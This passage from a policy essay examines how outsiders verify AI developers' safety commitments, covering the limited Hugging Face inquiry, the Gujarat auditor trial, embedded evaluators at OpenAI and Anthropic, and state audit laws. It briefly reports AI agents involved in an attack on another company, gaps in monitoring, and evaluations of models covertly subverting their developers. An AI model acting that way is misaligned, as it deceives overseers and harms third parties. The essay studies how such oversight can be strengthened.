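Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much security was damaged, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. It also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. Agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, but the investigators looked almost entirely at one week in July. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used that model.

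Because of these limits, the inquiry alone can't show whether OpenAI kept its safety commitments. A reviewer would also need to know which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for models used inside the company, and whether OpenAI had them in place that week. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but those advisers were working for the company under investigation.

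A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations. This seems a fair criticism of the investigation's scope. But on the questions OpenAI allowed, the investigators established much more than anyone could have learned from public documents, and their findings were unflattering to the company.

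### Does ease of observation explain what reviewers check?

Reviewers have checked some kinds of commitment several times and others hardly at all.

| Commitment | Published outside checks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or report on models | Several, by Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project | Public documents |
| Show that the risk from a model is low | Three by METR, all at Anthropic | The developer's argument, private evidence and METR's own tests |
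| Control AI agents used inside the company | METR's pilot at four developers, and the Hugging Face inquiry, though neither was a compliance review | Private records |
| Protect model weights | Scored by Wang and colleagues | The companies' public descriptions |
| Follow the framework's internal procedures | Promised by Anthropic and G42, with no result apparent from Anthropic | None published by Anthropic |
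| Halt development if safeguards are inadequate | Criticism of weakened promises by the Future of Life Institute | The wording of the promises |

Several groups have checked whether frameworks are online (the first row) because anyone can easily do so. Promises to halt get so little scrutiny beyond their wording partly because an outsider can't easily see whether a company should have stopped.

A preference for easier work does not explain the second row. METR has repeatedly assessed whether a model's risk is low, which is one of the hardest questions a reviewer can ask. It is much easier to establish from emails and dates whether staff followed a procedure, but no such result for Anthropic is public.

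A developer's limits on what outsiders can see and publish seem to matter more. Anthropic invited METR to examine its risk arguments, a task that suited METR's expertise. An insider could easily count the employees able to copy a model's weights, but the company might have good reasons to keep the number secret. The Hugging Face inquiry came after OpenAI had acknowledged an attack on another company.

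The scorecards can't settle the matter. Wang and colleagues gave points only for work that companies had described in public, so visible work was bound to score better. Every company in the Future of Life Institute's index also got a higher grade for information sharing than for existential safety, but this might be because nobody yet knows how to make a highly advanced AI system safe.

The private reviews are also a small and unusual sample, and METR staff were involved in all of them. Compliance reviews of several developers, by different firms with full access, would be a better test. If those reviewers still reported mainly on dates and signatures, lack of access could not be the reason.

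## What keeps verification from becoming a paperwork exercise?

Researchers have tested few of the proposed safeguards against superficial audits. The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India, where auditors had a clear standard but strong reasons not to apply it honestly.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

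Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two regions that needed these audits, left half under the old rules and randomly chose the other half for a package of four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
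- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the readings and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In 29% of audits under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement.

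Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. This is the trial's most important result for AI because it shows that better checking changed the plants' behavior as well as the auditors' reports.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply in other sectors. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but no reviewer has similar power over a developer that breaks a voluntary commitment.

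### When there is no legal limit to compare with

Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because the law set numeric limits. If the limit is 100 units and the auditor reports 95, but the agency then measures 140, the second reading suggests that the auditor's report was wrong and that the plant broke the law. But if two reviewers disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, neither report is necessarily false.

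A second team could repeat the factual parts of an AI review, for example by rerunning a test. That would expose an invented score, but it wouldn't show whether the true score was acceptable.

For matters of judgement, the second team could assess the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. If both teams gave 20 safeguards a pass or a fail and agreed on 18, the criteria would probably be clear enough to use. If they agreed on only 11, that would be little better than the 10 expected from tossing coins, and readers shouldn't rely on either team's results. Even if the teams agreed closely, both could have overlooked the same problem.

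Another option is to test reviewers by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have engineers switch off the monitoring of one AI agent in a test copy of the developer's system. A reviewer who missed this would clearly have failed, whatever "sufficient" means, but finding it would only show that the reviewer can find the kind of fault that somebody thought to plant.

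### Letting the reviewer choose the criteria

Having the reviewer choose the criteria can stop a developer from picking a measure it already passes. FTI chose the criteria for part of its audit of X.

OpenAI's newest agreements with outside assessors give them some of this freedom. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it is limited to that run. Apollo Research will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning models covertly working against their developers' intentions. One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This needs no numeric threshold, because a single clear attempt would disprove it. Another is that "strong evaluations" do not elicit subversion, which requires someone to decide which evaluations are strong.

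Reviewers can also choose criteria badly, or choose them after seeing the results. Publishing the criteria before looking at the evidence would prevent the second problem. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Even a carefully chosen criterion is only one reviewer's opinion of what the commitment requires, and the developer can reject it, as X did with FTI's recommendations on systemic risk.

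### Unannounced sampling

In Gujarat, auditors knew the odds of a repeat reading but not when the agency would visit. With a 20% chance of a check each time, an auditor who files one false report will usually get away with it, but one who files twelve has a 93% chance of at least one check. If the auditor keeps the gain from a false report either way, the penalty must be more than five times that gain for a single false report to leave the auditor worse off on average.

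A reviewer of an AI developer could similarly pick random days and ask for every monitoring alert from those days, so staff couldn't prepare only the records they expected to show. The reviewer needs broad access for this to work. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo won't find a problem in a model outside those limits by sampling randomly within them.

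### What staff can safely tell a reviewer

Employees often know which tests their colleagues distrust and which records a reviewer should request. METR interviewed key Anthropic employees for its 2025 review of the company's sabotage report. But employees may keep quiet if they think they could lose their jobs for talking, and a dispute at OpenAI has made this worry more pressing.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that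 former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and feared searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputes his account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe that talking to evaluators is dangerous will say less, even if they are mistaken.

A reviewer can reduce employees' fear of criticising their employer by interviewing a random group of them without managers present. Because the selection is random, an invitation doesn't mark anyone as a critic. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Confidentiality is harder to preserve in a small team. If only four engineers worked on a test, their manager may be able to guess who criticised it.

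Whistleblower protection is for employees who report a problem to a regulator or the public, and it helps most when they can point to a broken rule. An engineer who thinks a test is too weak may have no violation to report if the commitment never specified how good the test had to be. Developers could therefore state in employment contracts that staff may discuss any safety concern, including confidential details, with named reviewers. That would also make it easier to judge a dismissal like those at OpenAI.

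Employees could also help after the review. Homewood and colleagues suggest showing them a lightly redacted report under a non-disclosure agreement, mainly to assure them that the company is keeping its commitments. Employees who did the work under review could also point out where the reviewer misunderstood it.

### Who pays the reviewer and who can dismiss it

Plants in Gujarat's new system couldn't dismiss an auditor to get a better report, and the fixed fee stopped auditors from charging more for a favourable one. For similar evidence from credit ratings, Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

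Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants AI companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, partly because bond sellers could shop for favourable ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But for now it pays Accenture directly and runs a joint business group with it, Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

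Some evaluators have their own money. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's permission to get access. A central pool of funding would therefore make evaluators much more independent if its managers also chose the evaluator and the developer had to grant that evaluator access.

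Term limits for auditors are a weaker safeguard. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. A term limit can stop an auditor from getting too comfortable with a client, but it also regularly lets the client choose someone more lenient. To prevent what may have happened when X replaced FTI, a rule would have to restrict early dismissal and let someone other than the client choose the successor. Having someone else choose would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because a random draw from a handful of qualified evaluators could easily select one with the wrong skills or a conflict of interest.

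### A body that audits the auditors

In 2002, the US Congress tightened supervision of public companies' auditors by giving a private nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, power to decide who may perform these audits, investigate auditors and fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also propose certificates for different levels and specialties, which could help a generalist choose an expert. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, evaluators that might need accreditation themselves.

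The new body could develop the same habits as the auditors it supervises, since reading an auditor's files is easier than finding out whether the auditor's conclusions are right. The trial in Gujarat suggests that the body should repeat some of the auditors' work. If each audit costs $1 million, fully repeating one in five would add an average of $200,000 per audit. Repeating only the most important tests would cost less, but auditors might then take less care over the others.

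Even without a standard for AI safety, a body that oversees auditors could punish them for inventing results or hiding conflicts of interest. Punishing an auditor for calling weak safeguards "sufficient" would be harder, because the body would first have to write more detailed standards, and anyone writing them may not yet know enough to do so.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer for weeks or months, usually with access to unreleased models and internal systems. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, and embedded evaluators can examine these too. For example, they can check whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where its staff use the model.

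METR and Redwood Research tried a version of this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI accompanied them on site. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got only a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

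In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This commitment was much weaker, because a developer could keep it by showing an auditor a few documents.

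The two companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to the Reuters report that NDTV carried. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. It gave METR employee-like access in October and plans a middle tier of evaluators who will see less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval.

In November, OpenAI appointed Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

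The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What the team can examine | Internal systems, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods |
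| Staff it can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Staff whom OpenAI approves, though Apollo can suggest others |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the team can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

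OpenAI's terms fall well short of "employee-like access". If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff at all and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

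Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, so that readers at least know where the evidence stops. Nightingale researchers think the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could then publish its reasons for not reaching one, much as an accountant does in a disclaimer of opinion.

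Better access brings evaluators closer to the people they assess. Evaluators who share an office with a developer for months may adopt its assumptions, hesitate to embarrass people they like, or hope for a job there. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

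Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a regulator, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's new role looks a lot like contract work.

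Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues would also require a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. This would make it harder for evaluators to use a review to win a job with the developer, but a long waiting period could exclude many of the few people qualified to do the work. A developer could instead let a second team, which has never worked in its offices, examine the embedded team's evidence, though the developer would then have to trust more outsiders with its secrets.

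### Which problem each safeguard addresses

Most of these safeguards make reviewers more honest or better informed, but they don't supply the missing standard. Only reviewer-chosen criteria and an oversight body could do that directly.

| Safeguard | Main problem it addresses | Does it supply a missing standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and payment from a central pool | Weak incentive | No |
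| Repeat measurements | Weak incentive | No |
| Criteria chosen by the reviewer | Missing standard | Partly, but other reviewers may choose differently |
| Unannounced sampling | Weak incentive | No |
| Confidential interviews and whistleblower protection | Weak incentive for staff to speak | No |
| Limits on switching auditors | Weak incentive | No |
| A body that audits the auditors | Weak incentive and missing expertise | Only if it writes detailed standards |
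| Embedded evaluators | Missing expertise | No, though their findings could help somebody write one |

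## Should checking begin before standards are settled, and what have governments chosen?

California legislators tried several times in 2025 to make AI companies hire outside auditors. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to commission a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, and an early version of a bill on companion chatbots called for regular audits. Both bills passed without those clauses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, suggests that the main obstacle was disagreement or uncertainty over who could carry out an audit, which standards auditors should apply and how to hold a bad auditor to account, rather than a lack of interest.

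Legislators can wait until somebody settles these questions, or start anyway and hope that the answers come from practice.

### The case for waiting

Four trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued for waiting when they opposed AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors. They called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for such complex work. An audit produced under these conditions might be worse than no audit if customers and courts rely on it. The EU's platform audits show how this could happen, since services received positive opinions on duties they had defined for themselves.

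Early criteria can also outlast the reasons for them. Suppose a government had fixed its audit criteria in 2023, when most people used AI through chatbots. It might have told reviewers to test finished models for harmful answers. They would have had no reason to examine agents running inside a test environment, where the attack on Hugging Face began. By then, developers would have built their compliance software around the old criteria and audit firms would have trained their staff on them, giving both reasons to resist a change.

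TechNet's main worry is conflicting regimes. Ohio and Connecticut have been considering their own schemes for outside verification, and TechNet warned that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". Following several sets would cost developers money, but incompatibility is probably rarer than TechNet implies. If two states want different tests, a developer can run both. The rules are incompatible only if one state forbids what the other requires, for example if one orders the auditor to publish a finding that the other treats as confidential.

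Companies may also put less effort into compulsory audits than voluntary ones. O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment to satisfy a law, and that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

The trade groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits. TechNet and the Chamber also opposed the original plan for SB 813, which would have created a state commission to write the missing standards, though the Chamber was open to an amended version. The Chamber objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. That is a reasonable criticism of a small commission. But requiring standards first, and allowing only established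 bodies to write them, would delay checking for many years.

### The case for starting

If governments wait for settled standards before they start checking, developers still decide what counts as safe enough every time they release a model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, made this point in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, saying the public can't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework".

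Supporters also argue that reviewers learn which standards they need by trying to do the work. In a 2024 passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said that the right standards for testing AI weren't obvious, and that the way to find them was to build a prototype testing regime and gather evidence about it.

The flawed staff survey that METR found at Anthropic is a small example. A committee in 2025 probably wouldn't have drafted a standard for the answer options in staff surveys, but METR's review made it easy to write one in a sentence.

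But a lesson like this helps other reviewers only if somebody publishes it, and the details of what METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring stayed private. When reviews are confidential, each team could have to learn the same lesson on its own.

Anthropic has since become more impatient. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties of models above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared this to how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with the authorities able to block a model that does not meet high standards. But aircraft inspectors work from detailed requirements that engineers refined over decades, and AI testers do not yet have an equivalent.

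Anthropic's accompanying policy proposal is more modest and probably easier to carry out. An evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models, and publish a review of whether the report's reasoning was rigorous, noting any key claims the evaluator disagreed with. The evaluator could do this without an agreed threshold for acceptable risk.

Most arguments for waiting are objections to giving a verdict, such as certifying that a model is safe, which requires a settled standard. Without one, a reviewer can still report that a developer skipped a promised test or that its conclusion goes further than its evidence, and such reports create little false assurance.

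### When it pays to define conduct in advance

The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed a more general version of this choice in his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers can ban driving above 55 miles an hour, or ban driving at an "excessive speed" and let a court decide afterwards what was excessive. Kaplow calls the first a rule and the second a "standard". In auditing, a standard is supposed to remove vagueness, so "open-ended law" is a clearer name for the second here.

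A precise rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the right speed first. An open-ended law costs more each time anyone applies it, because drivers, lawyers and courts all have to work out what it means. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the situation comes up. Leaving aside differences in how people behave under the two laws, the precise rule is worth writing if:

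n × (b − a) > F

Here *F* is the extra cost of writing the precise rule, *n* is the number of times people will apply it, *b* is the cost of applying the open-ended law once, and *a* is the cost of applying the precise rule once.

The table applies this to two requirements for AI developers, with invented numbers.

| | Keep every version of a safety report | Test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack alone |
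|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of writing a precise rule | $50,000 | $3 million |
| Saving per review | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Reviews needed to recover the cost | 3 | 10 |
| Reviews before the rule goes out of date | 50 | 5 |
| Overall result | Gain of $950,000 | Loss of $1.5 million |

The rule for the cyberattack test saves much more per review, but it goes out of date before it has saved as much as it took to write. Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, so reviews will be infrequent for some time, which is another reason to leave difficult requirements open.

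These figures leave out the harm that a rule might prevent. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to obey a law if they know in advance what it requires. If a precise test made a developer even slightly more likely to catch a dangerous model, a loss of $1.5 million would be trivial. But a precise test that was wrong could make developers less likely to catch one, by giving them all the same false reassurance. The case for a precise rule therefore depends mainly on whether the people writing it know enough to get it right.

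The table also suggests that if a government writes the easiest rules first, it will start with records and deadlines, which reviewers already tend to favour because they are easy to observe. To avoid making that tendency worse, it would have to fund research on the harder tests at the same time.

Kaplow also explains how an open-ended law can become precise through use. Once a court decides that 70 miles an hour was excessive on a particular road, later courts can follow the decision and drivers can learn from it. AI reviews don't yet work this way. If METR decides that a safeguard is insufficient, other reviewers don't have to agree or explain why they disagree. For early reviews to build up a standard, somebody with authority would need to collect and publish reviewers' interpretations, and require later reviewers to follow them or explain why they didn't.

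### American auditors started before their standards

Financial auditing in the United States is probably the best precedent for checking before standards are settled. In 1933, the New York Stock Exchange began requiring audited accounts from companies applying for a listing, and federal laws of 1933 and 1934 required many companies to have independent audits. The accounting profession began its main series of bulletins on accounting principles only in 1939, and its members approved general auditing standards in 1948.

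Two important early auditing requirements came from a scandal. In late 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had approved the accounts for years. They had examined documents describing the stock but had not inspected it or asked the supposed customers whether they owed the company money. Neither step was standard practice until the profession adopted both in 1939.

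This supports the claim that practice can come before standards. Auditors learned what to require by making a serious mistake, and they corrected it within months. But investors had relied on worthless audits in the meantime, and critics expect AI reviewers to make the same mistake of checking paperwork about a thing instead of the thing itself.

Financial auditors also had advantages that AI reviewers lack. They could build on centuries of bookkeeping, and from 1934 the Securities and Exchange Commission had legal authority over how public companies reported their accounts. Most importantly, their mistake was easy to recognise once somebody checked whether the drugs were in the warehouse. If a reviewer wrongly approves a test of whether a model hides its abilities, there may be no similarly simple way to discover the error. The precedent is therefore encouraging for checks whose errors will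 come to light fairly soon and do limited damage, but it offers much less support for trusting early verdicts on rare catastrophes.

### Who supplies the missing standard

Governments have mostly chosen to start, but they have given the job of defining adequate conduct to very different people.

| Arrangement | Duty | Reviewer | Source of the criteria | Dates | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
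| White House Accord | Have an outsider assess the company's controls | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | The signatories, which promised to develop standards | Signed 29 September 2026, no deadlines | None |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must register, but developers need not hire one | Registered auditors, some with a state credential | Auditors propose their own methods for the credential | Criteria for the credential by 1 May 2027, compulsory registration from 2029 | Auditors can lose their registration or credential |
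| California's November proposals | Continuing independent testing of major developers | Auditors licensed by the state | The state sets a baseline, which auditors turn into tests | Need legislation | Would include emergency shutdown orders |
| Illinois' SB 315, as passed by the legislature | Yearly compliance audit of large developers | A third party that the developer hires | The bill, the developer's framework and general auditing standards | Every year | State officials can read the audit reports |
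| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | Outside evaluators and the European Commission | Independent experts wrote the Code, but developers set their own risk tiers | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The White House leaves it to the companies

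The White House Accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. They also promise to meet to "establish standards and best practices".

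President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the accord by saying that, under its terms, companies should press ahead and police themselves.

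The accord's criterion for the outside auditor is whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If it intends to monitor 10% of its coding agents' activity and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even if the other 90% includes an attack on another company. This criterion makes the auditor's job easier because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the controls are adequate.

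National Law Review notes that the accord also has no qualifications for auditors, no test of independence, no required methods and no duty to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the wording of the accord supports her point.

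National Law Review is more optimistic about what the accord could lead to. It notes that the signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law over time might make sense, and it suggests that a general duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a detailed technical rule. A general duty does seem the better structure. However, what people learn from starting early could be the reason to do it, and the accord will teach them little unless the companies publish what their auditors find. In early November, Desai was still urging the companies to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors and rules on conflicts of interest.

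### California regulates the auditors first

California addressed auditors first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 covers anyone who audits whether an AI company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the legal news site Mondaq. An auditor may not check its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the subject being audited. Each report must describe the limits of the audit and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

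SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law calls these auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs). The bill changed considerably before it passed. Under the version before the Assembly committee in July, a state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and a tougher one for safety, which would have included criteria for judging whether a developer's measures against foreseeable risks were adequate.

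The final law has no commission and no such standards. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant instead proposes the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it wants to use, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

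This leaves the auditors, rather than the state, to set the missing standard. It lets several methods compete, which may be sensible when nobody knows which is best. But developers choose whether to be audited and by whom, so a developer could pick the IVO with the easiest tests. The law lets developers pay IVOs market rates, provided that payment doesn't depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but an IVO could still go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

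Unlike the accord, SB 813 includes a way to collect lessons. Each IVO must give the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, and the agency must report on what its working groups find. These reports could eventually show where IVOs agree and where one is unusually lenient. But an IVO's first report can't come until at least 12 months after its designation, so if the agency started designating IVOs in May 2027, the legislature wouldn't get any IVO reports until at least May 2028.

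SB 813 also gives false assurance more serious consequences. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a company's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq reads this as possible protection for the company. But if the audit found a problem, a court might equally hold that against the company, since it would have known about the problem. A court could have to decide how much weight an audit deserves before anyone has agreed on what makes a good audit.

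### California reconsiders within weeks

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and the deadline for the auditor registry from 2029 to 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the new registry date. Newsom also used the order to ask a group of experts to recommend stronger measures by 16 November and to consider whether IVOs should be placed inside developers' offices.

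The report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* effectively puts the state back in charge of the standard. Under the proposal, as summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing would become compulsory during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

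This division of work addresses two weaknesses in SB 813. Developers could no longer avoid an audit, and IVOs would not choose their own definition of safety. CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluators itself, much as researchers assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat. But a standard set by the state could still be vague. If California's baseline requires "adequate" safeguards and leaves the rest to IVOs, two IVOs could still disagree about the same model.

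The emergency shutdown power raises a similar problem with higher stakes. Officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. "Compelling" and "serious" are open-ended, but that may be appropriate here because shutdowns should be rare and each would probably be different. Kaplow's analysis favours deciding the details afterwards in such cases.

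None of these proposals is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Illinois points to standards that may not exist

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled he would sign it. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it adds a requirement that they hire a third party every year to check their compliance. The description below comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which compared the two states in July.

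The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit. It must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose its methods and conflicts of interest in the report, which the lead auditor must sign. The developer publishes a summary, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report.

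The bill would require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a settled meaning for financial accounts, but not for a promise to reduce catastrophic risk. An accountant who found the criteria too vague for ISAE 3000 could still do the audit, because the law would require it, but could not claim to have followed that standard.

Much of the audit should still be possible. An auditor can check whether a developer updated its framework on time and gave senior staff the authority it promised them. But because the developer writes the framework, it also sets many of the audit's criteria, and it would be less likely to fail if the framework were vague. The required account of the auditor's methods should at least let outsiders see how the auditor interpreted the vague parts, if the public summary includes it.

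A draft congressional bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would go further by making large developers hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year to assess whether their frameworks are adequate and whether the developers follow them. A federal centre would write standards of practice for IVOs and could revoke their licences. This would address TechNet's complaint about conflicting state regimes better than further waiting would, but the version the committee described was only a discussion draft.

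### The EU lets the Commission reject a developer's answer

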